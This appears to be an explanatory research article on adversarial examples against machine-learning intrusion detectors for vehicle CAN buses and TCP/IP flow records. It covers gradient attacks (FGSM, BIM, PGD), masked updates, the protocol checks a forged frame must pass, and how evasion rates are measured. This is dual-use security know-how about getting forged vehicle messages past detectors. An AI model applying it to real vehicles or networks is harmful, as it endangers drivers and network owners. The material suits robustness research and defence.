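# Valid adversarial examples for network and vehicle-bus data: field masks, value ranges and protocol rules

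## Messages, detectors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the textbook case, faint noise added to a photograph stops an image classifier from recognising the subject, although a person still can. Intrusion detection systems monitor the traffic on a computer network, or on the wiring inside a vehicle, and label it normal or malicious. Many of them now rely on machine learning, which gives them the same weakness.

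A network packet or vehicle message has to follow a protocol, whereas a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. A receiver may discard a message that breaks the protocol's rules, so an altered message can evade a detector and still fail as an attack. Researchers who test detectors therefore try to keep their altered messages valid, mainly by freezing some fields and limiting the values of others. Some consider this enough. Others also require the fields to be consistent with one another, and a stricter group counts only changes to real traffic, not changes to the numbers a detector computes from it.

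### Frames on a vehicle bus

Most modern vehicles contain a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires that links the vehicle's small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs). Each ECU broadcasts short messages, called frames, to every other ECU on the bus. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) defines the classical data frame, whose standard form has the following layout.

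| Field | Length | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Start of frame | 1 bit | Synchronises the receivers |
| Identifier | 11 bits | Names the content and sets the priority |
| Remote request bit | 1 bit | Separates a data frame from a request for data |
| Control bits | 2 bits | Format marker and a reserved bit |
| Data length code (DLC) | 4 bits | Number of data bytes that follow, 0 to 8 |
| Data | 0 to 64 bits | The content |
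| Error-check code (CRC) | 15 bits and a delimiter | Lets receivers detect corrupted bits |
| Acknowledgement | 2 bits | Receivers confirm a correct frame here |
| End of frame | 7 bits | Closes the message |

A frame with eight data bytes is 108 bits long, not counting extra bits that the transmitter inserts to keep the receivers synchronized. An extended format has a 29-bit identifier and is otherwise much the same.

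A message's identifier also determines its priority. When two ECUs start sending at the same moment, each sends its identifier bit by bit while reading the wire, where a 0 overrides a 1. An ECU that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops sending. For example, if one ECU sends identifier 0x102 (binary 00100000010) and another sends 0x45D (10001011101), they differ at the first bit, so the second stops there and the first continues without interruption. The lowest identifier always has priority, as explained in *Controller Area Network classic (CAN CC)*, a guide from the industry association CAN in Automation (CiA). Changing an identifier therefore changes both the message's meaning and its priority.

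To compute the CRC, the sender treats everything from the start of the frame to the end of the data as a binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial of degree 15 and appends the remainder. Receivers repeat the division and reject the frame if the results don't match. This guards against electrical noise but not forgery, because a forger can recompute the code for the altered frame, as Lampe and Meng (2023) point out in *can-train-and-test*. CAN also has no authentication, so a receiver cannot tell which ECU sent a frame.

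Inside the data field, each physical quantity or flag occupies a fixed group of bits, called a signal. Every frame with the same identifier uses the same arrangement. For example, one identifier might hold four wheel speeds of two bytes each. *CANdito* (Longari, Nichelini and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example in which one identifier holds two 16-bit accelerator readings, a two-bit counter and a four-bit manufacturer-specific checksum, separate from the CRC. Manufacturers keep these arrangements secret and vary them between models, so a researcher who knows the CAN format may still not know which data bits are a speed and which are a checksum.

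### Packets and flow records

Data on office networks and the internet usually travels in TCP/IP packets. A packet's outer header holds the source and destination addresses, the total length, a limit on how many routers may forward the packet, and a checksum. A second header, for the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), holds the port numbers that identify the programs at each end, sequence numbers that put the data in order, flags that open and close the connection, and another checksum. The content comes after the two headers.

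Many network detectors process flow records instead of individual packets. To make a flow record, a program groups the packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol, then computes one row of statistics for the group. For example, if a connection has five packets of 60, 60, 40, 500 and 1,340 bytes spread over 0.2 seconds, its flow record might list a duration of 0.2 seconds, 5 packets, 2,000 total bytes, a mean packet size of 400 bytes and a rate of 10,000 bytes per second. Real records have dozens of such columns.

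The packets cannot be recovered from the record above, because very many different packet sequences produce it. Some records correspond to no possible packets. For example, five packets that total 2,000 bytes cannot have a mean size of 450 bytes. Researchers call the numbers a model receives the feature space, and they call the real packets or frames the traffic space or problem space.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

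The simplest detectors apply hand-written rules, for instance that frames with a certain identifier must have a certain number of data bytes. Learned detectors extract patterns from recorded traffic. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (Sharmin, Mansor and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which 38 of 41 CAN detectors from 2020 to 2022 flagged departures from normal behaviour without relying on a list of known attack signatures.

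Some CAN detectors use only the timing and order of identifiers, while others use the data field, either as raw bits or as decoded signals. *CANMentor* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these. It turns each frame into 76 numbers (11 identifier bits, 64 data bits and the time since the previous frame) and feeds the model a window of consecutive frames. It pads data fields shorter than eight bytes with zeros. The 76 numbers don't include the DLC or the CRC, so a frame with two data bytes gives the model the same data bits as a frame with those two bytes followed by six zero bytes, although they are different messages on the bus.

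A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and it outputs a probability for each label. Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is large when that probability is low. Classifiers suit both frames and flow records. The main limitation of classifiers, as Sharmin and colleagues note, is that they detect only the kinds of attack in their training data.

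An anomaly detector of the unsupervised kind needs no attack examples. It learns to reproduce normal traffic and treats failure to reproduce something as a sign of trouble. CANdito, the system that Longari and colleagues built, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It takes windows of 40 frames with the same identifier and scores each window by the squared reconstruction error,

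$$e = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the real window and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one. The alarm threshold is the 99.99th percentile of the scores. If those scores come from clean traffic, about one clean window in 10,000 will raise a false alarm. Other systems predict the next message and score the gap between the prediction and what arrives. An attacker facing a classifier tries to raise the probability of "normal"; an attacker facing an anomaly detector tries to push $e$ below the threshold.

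CANdito also discards constant bits, counters and checksums before the model runs, because including them did not improve detection. Breaking a checksum inside the data field therefore doesn't change the model's score, but an ECU that verifies the checksum may reject the frame. Someone testing robustness cannot tell from the score alone whether such a message would work.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

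Write $x$ for the list of numbers the model receives, $y$ for the correct label, $\theta$ for the model's internal weights and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, the change to add, that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits it. The second condition keeps all $m$ numbers within their range, here 0 to 1. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version, which minimises the loss for a label the attacker chooses. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted versions have the same aim, because anything not labelled "malicious" is labelled "normal". Against an anomaly detector, the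 attacker minimises $e$ instead.

Solving this requires knowing which way to push each number. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ supplies that: it is a list of slopes, one per input, each measuring how fast the loss rises when that input rises slightly and the rest stay put. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only the signs of the slopes and moving every input by the full budget in one step. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

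$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Suppose a toy detector's malice score is $0.5x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To lower the score, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from $x_1$ and $x_3$ and adds 0.1 to $x_2$. The score falls by $0.1 \times (0.5 + 2 + 1) = 0.35$. If the protocol forbids any change to $x_2$, the score can fall by at most 0.15.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size $m$ (here a weight, not the number of inputs), the output can shift by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a large one when $n$ is large. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale gave a simple linear classifier an error rate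 of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same reasoning suggests that messages should be somewhat harder to exploit than images, since they have fewer inputs and protocols keep some of them fixed. This may not hold, because a model with few inputs may put a large weight on each.

One big step assumes that the slopes stay the same along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is

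$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)) \big\}, \qquad x_0 = x,$$

with step size $\alpha$. The clip function moves any value that has strayed back to the nearest limit, and it enforces the budget and the legal range together. For a pixel that starts at 250 with a budget of 16, the budget would allow 266, but the range ends at 255, so 255 is the ceiling. On 50,000 photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterated method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at budgets below 48 out of 255, and with finer perturbations that left the picture recognisable. They also cautioned that none of these methods guarantees a wrong answer.

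Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the clip with a more general operation. In the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made standard,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big( x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)) \big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ returns a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. If the region is a box, with separate limits for each input, then $\Pi$ is just clipping, and PGD and BIM are the same procedure apart from the starting point, which in PGD is often random. FGSM is the case of a single step. Nothing in the formula demands a box, though. In principle the permitted region can be any set for which someone can compute a nearest point, including one that protocol rules define.

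All three formulas require the gradient, and hence the model's weights. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the detector, while a black-box attacker has no knowledge of its inner workings. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and compute perturbations on that. These often work on the real detector too, though they are less effective. Goodfellow and colleagues generated altered digits on one network and tested them on another. The second network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of the digits tailored to it.

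### Why messages are not images

These methods were developed on images, where any combination of legal pixel values is a valid picture. Kurakin and colleagues treated each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and used a step size of 1, so every step produced another legal value. They also printed the altered pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, which added no validity rules, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

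If a detector encodes identifier 0x102 as eleven bits and FGSM perturbs them with a budget of 0.1, the bits become values such as 0.1 and 0.9, which no CAN controller can transmit. Rounding these values restores the original identifier exactly. With a budget of 0.6, rounding instead flips every bit that the gradient pushes towards the opposite value. If only the last bit flips, the identifier becomes 0x103, which may belong to a different ECU or to none. Small perturbations don't suit the DLC either, because it has nine legal values and each specifies how many bytes the sender must transmit.

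A small change also means something different in a message than in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an image classifier should ignore changes finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image file discards them. In a message, even the smallest possible change, one bit, can alter the meaning. In the car that Verma, Bridges and colleagues tested for *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data and introduction of the ROAD* (2024), one bit controlled whether the reversing lights were reported on or off.

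### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in research on valid adversarial examples. Two contain flow records from computer networks and three contain CAN frames. Zago, Longari and colleagues (2020) recorded one of the CAN datasets, *ReCAN*, from two cars and three trucks.

| Dataset | Age | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Released 2009; traffic from 1998 | Real attack programs, run on a simulated military network |
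| UNSW-NB15 | Released 2015 | Synthetic, from a commercial traffic generator in a laboratory |
| Car-Hacking | Released 2018; one Hyundai Sonata | Real injected frames, sent at very high rates |
| ReCAN | Released 2020; recorded 2018–2019 | None; researchers add synthetic ones |
| ROAD | Released 2020; one car from the mid-2010s | Real injected frames; simulated masquerades |

NSL-KDD's traffic predates most of today's internet services. The Car-Hacking dataset has a less obvious problem. When Verma and colleagues decoded its signals, they found that the car was being driven in the normal recordings but not during the attacks, so a detector could score well by telling a parked car from a moving one. The injected frames also arrive so fast that a simple check of message timing catches them. A good result on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the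 data bytes.

ROAD, which Verma and colleagues recorded themselves, is better on both counts. The car was running on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, throughout the attacks, and the team confirmed the physical effect of each one. Its masquerade attacks, in which forged frames replace those of a silenced ECU, are partly artificial because the team made them by deleting the legitimate frame before each forged one in recordings of real injections. However, the forged frames themselves travelled on a real bus and affected a real car, unlike those in attacks written into a log file afterwards. Both datasets remain in use, and Liu and colleagues tested their 2026 system on both.

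## What makes a message valid, and what happens when it is not

Researchers who call an altered message "valid" may mean any of four things. The weakest is that each field holds a value its bits can encode. They may also mean that the message as a whole is well-formed (it obeys the protocol's format), accepted (the receiver acts on it) or effective (it has the effect the sender wanted).

| Level | Requirement | A forged CAN frame that fails here |
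|---|---|---|
| Possible values | Each field's bits can encode its value | One identifier bit is 0.3 |
| Well-formed | The message obeys the format | The DLC is 4 but eight data bytes follow |
| Accepted | The receiver acts on the message | No ECU uses the identifier |
| Effective | The sender gets the intended result | The next genuine frame corrects the forged speed at once |

Each level usually depends on the one before, but there are exceptions. The DLC's four bits can encode any number from 0 to 15, but Bosch permits senders to use only 0 to 8. A DLC of 12 is nevertheless not one of the five types of error that Bosch requires controllers to react to. According to CAN in Automation's *Implementation Guide for the CAN Protocol*, controllers by convention read any DLC above 8 as 8 and expect eight data bytes. They therefore accept a frame with a DLC of 12 and eight data bytes, even though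 it breaks the format. A researcher who discards every test frame that departs from the specification will lose a few that would have worked.

### An altered frame on the CAN bus

In an invented example, a frame has identifier 0x102 and a DLC of 4. Byte 1 holds a checksum, byte 2 a counter, and bytes 3 and 4 a speed. A researcher perturbs the row of numbers that represents this frame in a log, then rounds the results so that every field holds a possible value again.

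To send the frame, an ECU's processor would pass it to a CAN controller, which puts the bits on the bus (KTH, 2011). An ordinary controller sends only as many data bytes as the DLC states. If the perturbation changed the DLC from 4 to 2 but left four data bytes in the row, the controller would send only two of them, and the speed would be left out. The frame on the bus would be well-formed but would differ from the one the detector scored.

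Special hardware could force all four bytes onto the wire, but receivers would still read the 15 bits after the second byte as the CRC, even though those bits belong to the speed. For arbitrary data, those bits match the correct CRC about once in 32,768 times.

A DLC can match the number of data bytes and still be wrong for the message's identifier. Groza and Murvay, in *Efficient Intrusion Detection with Bloom Filtering in Controller Area Networks (CAN)*, found that each identifier in their recordings had one fixed data length. If messages with identifier 0x102 always carry four bytes, a two-byte version obeys the CAN format, but the receiving software may not be able to use it.

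#### The frame's error-check code

Altering the speed does not cause a CRC error, because the controller computes the code from whatever data the processor supplies. The CRC detects damage that happens after that point. According to Bosch, it detects any odd number of wrong bits, up to five wrong bits scattered through the frame, and any burst of errors shorter than 15 bits. Researchers who perturb logged data can therefore ignore the CRC, unless they plan to replay a raw recording of the bits.

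When a controller detects a CRC or format error, it sends six identical bits in a row. This sequence never occurs in the main part of a normal frame, because CAN senders insert an opposite bit after any five identical bits. Every other controller therefore detects an error too and, as CiA explains, the frame is aborted for all of them. The sender then retransmits the frame. Each failure adds 8 to the sender's error count and each success subtracts 1. The sender disconnects itself from the bus when the count reaches 256, so 32 failures in a row are enough to disconnect it.

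A detector that reads the bus through an ordinary controller doesn't receive the aborted frame either, so its model never classifies it. Groza and Murvay left wrong CRCs and malformed frames out of their analysis because CAN's own error handling deals with them.

None of these checks covers what the data means. *Control System Level Intrusion Detection on J1939 Heavy-Duty Vehicle Buses*, by Jichici, Berdich and colleagues, shows the layout of one truck frame that packs 20 signals into eight bytes, including a 16-bit speed and a two-bit parking-brake switch. Adding 4 to the first byte changes the parking-brake switch but leaves the frame well-formed. Groza and Murvay recorded almost a million frames from a high-end car that uses CAN FD, a newer version of CAN with up to 64 data bytes. Of the 89 identifiers, 15 had identical data in every frame. CAN controllers would accept an altered version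 of any of these frames, although the car never sent one during the recording.

#### Identifiers that no unit uses

Suppose the perturbation also changed identifier 0x102 to 0x103. According to the University of Aberdeen's *The Controller Area Network (CAN) Link Layer*, each ECU discards frames whose identifiers match none of its filters. If no ECU has a filter for 0x103, the frame has no effect.

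The sender can't tell whether any ECU acted on its message. Under Bosch's rules, every controller that computes a matching CRC sends an acknowledgement, whether or not its ECU uses the message. Bosch's guarantee that either all nodes accept a message or none does covers only these error checks. An acknowledgement is therefore evidence only that the frame was well-formed.

Most identifiers are unused in a given car. Wang, Lu and Qu (2018), in *An Entropy Analysis based Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, found 223 in use in a 2016 Ford Fusion, 10.88% of the 11-bit total, and put the usual share at about 10% to 20%. If the used identifiers were scattered at random, replacing a message's identifier with a random one would hit another used identifier about one time in nine. The data would then reach software designed for different data. According to Lampe and Meng, ECUs generally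 don't respond to invalid identifiers, but valid identifiers with random data can make them behave erratically.

Whether an unused identifier matters depends on the attacker's aim. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to mislead a particular ECU must choose from the car's own identifiers, but one who only wants to disturb the bus can choose any. A frame with a low, unused identifier still takes priority over higher-numbered messages and delays them, even though no ECU accepts it.

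Some cars have further barriers that aren't in the CAN specification. Wang and colleagues consider a filter outside the ECU that blocks frames whose identifiers don't belong to that ECU. A 2016 Chevrolet Silverado cut Lampe and Meng off from the bus when they sent too many forged frames too quickly, but a 2011 Chevrolet Impala rarely did. Such a limit depends on how quickly frames are sent, so checking them one at a time would miss it.

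#### Checksums and counters inside the data

Finally, the altered frame must pass the checks on the checksum and counter in its own data. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardizes vehicle software, publishes a widely used scheme for these checks. In its *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), the sender's software adds control values to safety-related data, and the receiver's software verifies them. These are mainly a counter, a CRC and a Data ID, a number that identifies the piece of data. The scheme has several variants, called profiles. Profiles 1 and 2 suit buses such as CAN, according to *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011).

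The counter reveals lost, repeated and out-of-order messages. Suppose the last good frame had a counter of 5 and the receiver tolerates increases of up to 2. A frame with 6 passes, and so does one with 7, because the receiver assumes that one message was lost. A frame with 5 counts as a repeat, and one with 9 counts as out of sequence. Lib.rs' *e2e-protection*, an open-source version, has a CAN-style profile with a four-bit counter that runs from 0 to 14. The rules forbid the value 15, even though it fits in the field.

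The checksum in that profile has eight bits. If the perturbation changes the speed but not the checksum, the checksum will almost certainly be wrong. A random checksum would be correct once in 256 tries on average.

| | CRC at the end of the frame | Checksum inside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by | Sender's CAN controller | Sender's software |
| Checked by | Every controller on the bus | Software in the ECUs that use the message |
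| Result of a mismatch | All controllers drop the frame and the sender retries | The receiving software decides |
| Effect of altering logged data | None, because the controller computes a new code | A mismatch, unless the researcher also updates the checksum |

A frame that fails the inner check has already passed every check on the bus, so a recording of the bus shows nothing unusual. AUTOSAR requires the receiving software to handle the result, but how it reacts depends on the application. The software must tolerate some bad messages, but too many CRC failures may trigger a safety reaction, such as switching to a safe state. A run of rejected messages can therefore affect the car even though the software doesn't use their data.

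These checks are designed to detect faults rather than stop attackers. AUTOSAR lists masquerading among the faults that the Data ID and CRC can reveal, but the CRC formulas are public and the Data ID is a configuration value, not a secret key. Someone who knows where the checksum is and how the manufacturer configured it can compute a correct one. A researcher with a public dataset usually doesn't know either, so they may not be able to tell whether an altered frame would pass.

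### Packets on a TCP/IP network

A packet on a computer network passes through several devices, and each checks only part of it. Four of TCP's flags matter here. SYN opens a connection, ACK confirms received data, FIN closes the connection and RST aborts it. The TCP rules below come from the standard *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, August 2022).

| Fault | Device that drops the packet | Further response |
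|---|---|---|
| Wrong Ethernet check code | Network card or switch | None |
| Wrong IP header checksum (version 4) | Next router or receiving computer | None |
| Total length greater than the bytes that arrived | Receiving computer | None |
| Wrong TCP checksum | Receiving computer | None |
| No connection or waiting program at that port | Receiving computer | Sends a reset |
| Sequence number outside the expected range | Receiving computer | Sends an acknowledgement |
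| ACK missing in an open connection | Receiving computer | None |
| SYN in an open connection | Receiving computer | Sends an acknowledgement; older software may reset the connection |

The TCP checksum covers the TCP header, the content, the two IP addresses and the segment's length. The sender adds these up as 16-bit words and inverts the result. TCP has no field for the segment's length, so the receiver works it out from the IP header. Editing only the source address or the total length of a recorded packet therefore breaks the TCP checksum as well.

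A wrong checksum is easy to repair, because network hardware or software computes checksums when it sends a packet, just as a CAN controller computes the CRC. If a set of adversarial examples contains wrong checksums, someone has usually edited a recording without rebuilding the packets. Readers can infer little from these errors about whether an attacker could have sent correct versions.

Connection state is harder to fix. Suppose a receiver expects byte 5,001 next and has room for 1,000 bytes. It accepts data that falls at least partly within bytes 5,001 to 6,000. If a 100-byte segment starts at 4,950, the receiver discards the 51 bytes it already has and processes the other 49. If a segment starts at 7,000, the receiver drops it and sends an acknowledgement that repeats which byte it expects. The second segment is well formed, and the same bytes would be acceptable later in the connection.

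State also determines which flag combinations are invalid. SYN and ACK together are the normal reply to a connection request, but a server waiting for requests answers that combination with a reset. A packet with no flags fails both at a waiting server and in an open connection. A packet with both SYN and FIN is a request to open and close a connection at once. Under Eddy's rules, a waiting server answers the SYN and queues the rest for later, though many firewalls drop this combination before it reaches the server.

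Firewalls can be stricter than the standard in other ways. Eddy notes that a SYN packet may legally contain data, although some firewalls treat this as suspicious. The same packet may therefore get through on one network and not on another, so protocol rules alone are not enough to determine whether it will get through.

Unlike a malformed CAN frame, a packet that the receiver drops may still reach the detector, because a detector that monitors the wire between two computers captures packets before the receiver checks them. Dropped packets can add to the packet count, total bytes and duration in the flow record, even though they contribute nothing to the connection. For an attack on a flow-based detector to work, the receiver must accept the packets that do the harm, but it can drop others.

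### Flow records that match no traffic

When the perturbation changes a flow record directly, there may be no packet to drop. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of invalid values that standard attacks can produce, including negative port numbers and a time-to-live of 257. Time-to-live, the header's forwarding limit, has eight bits, so it can't exceed 255.

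Values like these are a side effect of scaling. Models usually receive port numbers divided by the maximum of 65,535, so port 80 becomes about 0.0012. If FGSM subtracts a budget of 0.1 and nobody clips the result, the record has port −6,473. A budget of about 0.012 is enough to raise a time-to-live of 254 to 257.

Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 prevents both errors, but it doesn't prevent impossible combinations of values. For example, a record could list the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) as its protocol and also count three SYN flags. Each value is possible on its own, but no sequence of packets could produce the record because UDP, unlike TCP, has no flags.

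No receiver rejects such a record, because only the detector reads it. The model accepts any number as input, so it classifies a record containing −6,473 as readily as one containing 80. An attacker could exploit this only by altering records before they reach the detector. That is a very different attack from sending traffic, because it requires access to the defender's monitoring system.

A validity check that is too strict rejects genuine traffic, and two of the rules Alhussien and colleagues use would do this. One counts a TCP window above 255 as invalid. The window is the amount of data a receiver is ready to take, and Eddy gives its field 16 bits, enough for values up to 65,535. The limit of 255 probably reflects how their dataset, UNSW-NB15, stores that column. The other rule counts DNS over TCP as invalid. DNS, which translates website names into addresses, mostly uses UDP, but it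 uses TCP for some purposes, such as answers too long for one UDP packet.

### What an evasion rate measures

Most studies report an evasion rate, the share of altered attacks that the detector labels normal. A high rate shows that the model is easy to fool, not that anyone could carry out an attack. The share of attempts that amount to a working attack is

$$P(\text{fooled and effective}) = P(\text{fooled}) \times P(\text{effective} \mid \text{fooled}).$$

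Suppose a researcher alters 1,000 attack messages and 900 of them fool the detector. Of these, 300 are well-formed, receivers would accept 120 of the well-formed messages, and 60 of the accepted messages would still do what the attacker wanted. The evasion rate is 90%, but only 6% of the altered messages are working attacks.

To find the share of messages that both evade the detector and are effective, the researcher has to check the messages that fooled the detector, not a general sample. Multiplying the evasion rate by the overall share of effective messages can give the wrong answer because the two may be related. A larger perturbation tends to fool the model more often and also to break more rules.

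The success rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 altered messages were well-formed, including the 300 that fooled the detector. The rate is 30% if malformed messages count as failed attempts and 75% if they are left out. The first figure measures how often the attack method produces a well-formed message that fools the detector. The second measures how often the detector is fooled by well-formed messages, the kind it would actually receive. If a paper reports only "success on valid examples", the figure could be either rate.

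The levels also differ in how hard they are to check. A program can test whether values are possible and whether a message is well-formed using only a recorded dataset and the protocol's specification. Testing acceptance requires the receiver's software, or a good model of it that includes the checksums in the data and the state of the connection. Testing the effect requires a target to observe. A study using a public CAN log can normally establish the first two levels and rule out some failures at the third, for example by checking that an identifier appears in the car's normal traffic.

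## The view that masks and value ranges are enough

Many researchers who test CAN detectors freeze the identifier and the length, let the data bytes vary between 0 and 255, and consider the result valid. They argue that a sensible attacker would copy a legitimate identifier, length and timing and alter only the data, because ECUs send and accept only identifiers that the manufacturer configured, and their firmware sets each message's length. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, reason that receivers would reject a frame with any other identifier or length, or that no real car would produce one. The controller supplies a correct CRC, so the bus will carry every frame in which only the data has changed.

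The attacks in CAN datasets fit this description. In what *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) calls malfunction attacks, the attacker watches the bus for valid identifiers and then sends wrong data under them. Liu and colleagues describe masquerade attackers, who also keep to the usual timing of the messages they replace. A detector that checks only identifiers, lengths and timing is unlikely to catch such an attacker, so it is reasonable to test how a detector handles the data bytes.

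This approach is also cheap. It needs a recorded log and the CAN specification, but not the manufacturer's secret signal layouts.

### The masked update

The methods from image research need only small additions to respect these limits. Each step changes the row of numbers $x$ to

$$x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{round}\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(x + m \odot \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the mask, a list with a 1 for each number that may change and a 0 for each that may not. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues give pseudocode for an update of this kind in *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*.

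The gradient step and the clipping work as in BIM. Between them, the mask cancels any change to the frozen fields. At the end, rounding turns the result into whole numbers that a frame can hold.

Suppose a toy detector receives the DLC and eight data bytes, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and flags any frame that scores above 1.4. An invented frame has a DLC of 4 and the data bytes 100, 254, 1 and 40. The software that prepares the log fills the other four places with zeros. The attacker wants a lower score, so they move each number against the sign of its weight. The step size is 2.6 and the budget is 5. Bytes 6 to 8 have zero weight, so the table leaves them out.

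| Input | Start | Weight | Mask | After the step | After clipping | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLC | 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Byte 1 | 100 | +0.02 | 1 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97 |
| Byte 2 | 254 | −0.01 | 1 | 256.6 | 255 | 255 |
| Byte 3 | 1 | +0.03 | 1 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Byte 4 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Byte 5 (padding) | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original frame scores 2 + 2 − 2.54 + 0.03 = 1.49, so the detector flags it. The altered frame scores 2 + 1.94 − 2.55 + 0 = 1.39 and passes as normal. A second step would move byte 1 to 94.4, but the budget limits it to 95. Bytes 2 and 3 are already at the ends of their range. The score is then 1.35, and no further step can lower it.

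Without the mask, the first step would also have changed the DLC from 4 to 1 and the padding byte from 0 to 3, and the score would have dropped to −0.23. The detector would have looked very fragile, but almost all of the drop would have come from values the attacker cannot use.

The order of some operations matters. The mask has to multiply the step, because multiplying the updated row would set every frozen field to zero. Clipping and rounding can happen in either order if all the limits are whole numbers. With a budget of 2.5, however, a byte that starts at 100 has an upper limit of 102.5, and rounding after clipping can raise it to 103, which is over the budget.

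### Bytes that are not on the bus

Byte 5 has a mask value of 0 in the example only because the DLC is 4. In a frame with eight data bytes, it would be a real byte and the attacker could change it. If a log contains frames of different lengths, the mask must therefore depend on each frame's DLC.

The mask also depends on where the padding goes. If the zeros follow the data, the mask should have a 1 in each of the first n positions, where n is the frame's DLC. Hossain and Moriano put the zeros in front, so a four-byte frame with the data 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, and the mask should have its 1s in the last n positions.

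They describe all eight positions as changeable and mention no mask that depends on the DLC, so a perturbation could alter the padding in a frame shorter than eight bytes. Those changes would never reach the bus, and a detector there would compute a different score from the one in the experiment. How much this matters depends on how many of the altered frames were short.

### Small steps and large jumps

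Rounding at every step can stop an attack completely. If a byte is at 100 and the step size is 0.4, each step moves it to 100.4 and rounding returns it to 100, however many steps the attacker takes. With rounding only at the end, ten steps bring the byte to 104. The intermediate rows then contain fractions that no frame can hold, and the final rounding may undo the evasion, so the researcher has to score the rounded frame again.

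Flags are the extreme case because, like single identifier bits, they change only if one step covers at least half their range. In an experiment that treats ROAD's reversing-light bit as a separate input and takes small steps, the attacker would appear unable to change it, although flipping a bit is about the easiest change an attacker could make.

If the experiment perturbs whole bytes instead, flags may change too easily. Adding 1 to a byte of 127 gives 128, which changes its bits from 01111111 to 10000000. If that byte holds eight flags, the smallest possible perturbation has reversed all of them.

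Signals that span two bytes cause a similar problem. Each of the four wheel speeds that the ROAD attackers forged takes up two bytes. Each step in the high byte adds 256 to the signal, so raising each byte by only 5 raises the signal by 5 × 256 + 5 = 1,285. If one unit were 0.01 km/h, the speed would rise by 12.85 km/h.

The same budget can also rule out a tiny change in speed. Raising a two-byte speed signal from 255 to 256 changes the high byte from 0 to 1 and the low byte from 255 to 0, so a one-unit change in speed requires a change of 255 in one byte. A per-byte budget therefore limits how much the model's inputs change, which may have little to do with how much the physical quantity changes.

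If an attack already uses an extreme value, clipping allows that value to change in only one direction. *ATHENA* (2025) describes ROAD's coolant-temperature and speedometer attacks as setting one byte to its maximum, 255. Clipping leaves that byte unchanged when the gradient points upwards, and when it points downwards, the perturbation makes the false reading slightly less extreme.

### Where the ranges come from

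Some of the limits used for clipping come from the protocol, which restricts a data byte to values from 0 to 255 and a TCP window to 16 bits. Others come only from a dataset, such as the cap of 255 that Alhussien and colleagues applied to the TCP window in UNSW-NB15.

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) takes every limit from the data. Li scales each column of a flow record so that the smallest value in the training set becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then clips the altered record to that range. This excludes any legal value outside the column's range in the training set.

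It also makes the same budget allow very different changes in different columns. As Li notes, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of several thousand bytes in a byte-count column that runs to about 100,000, but a change of only 0.05 in a flag. A flow of 2,000 bytes could grow to 7,000, and the flag would take a value that no flag can have. One unusually large flow in the training data can stretch a column's range this much.

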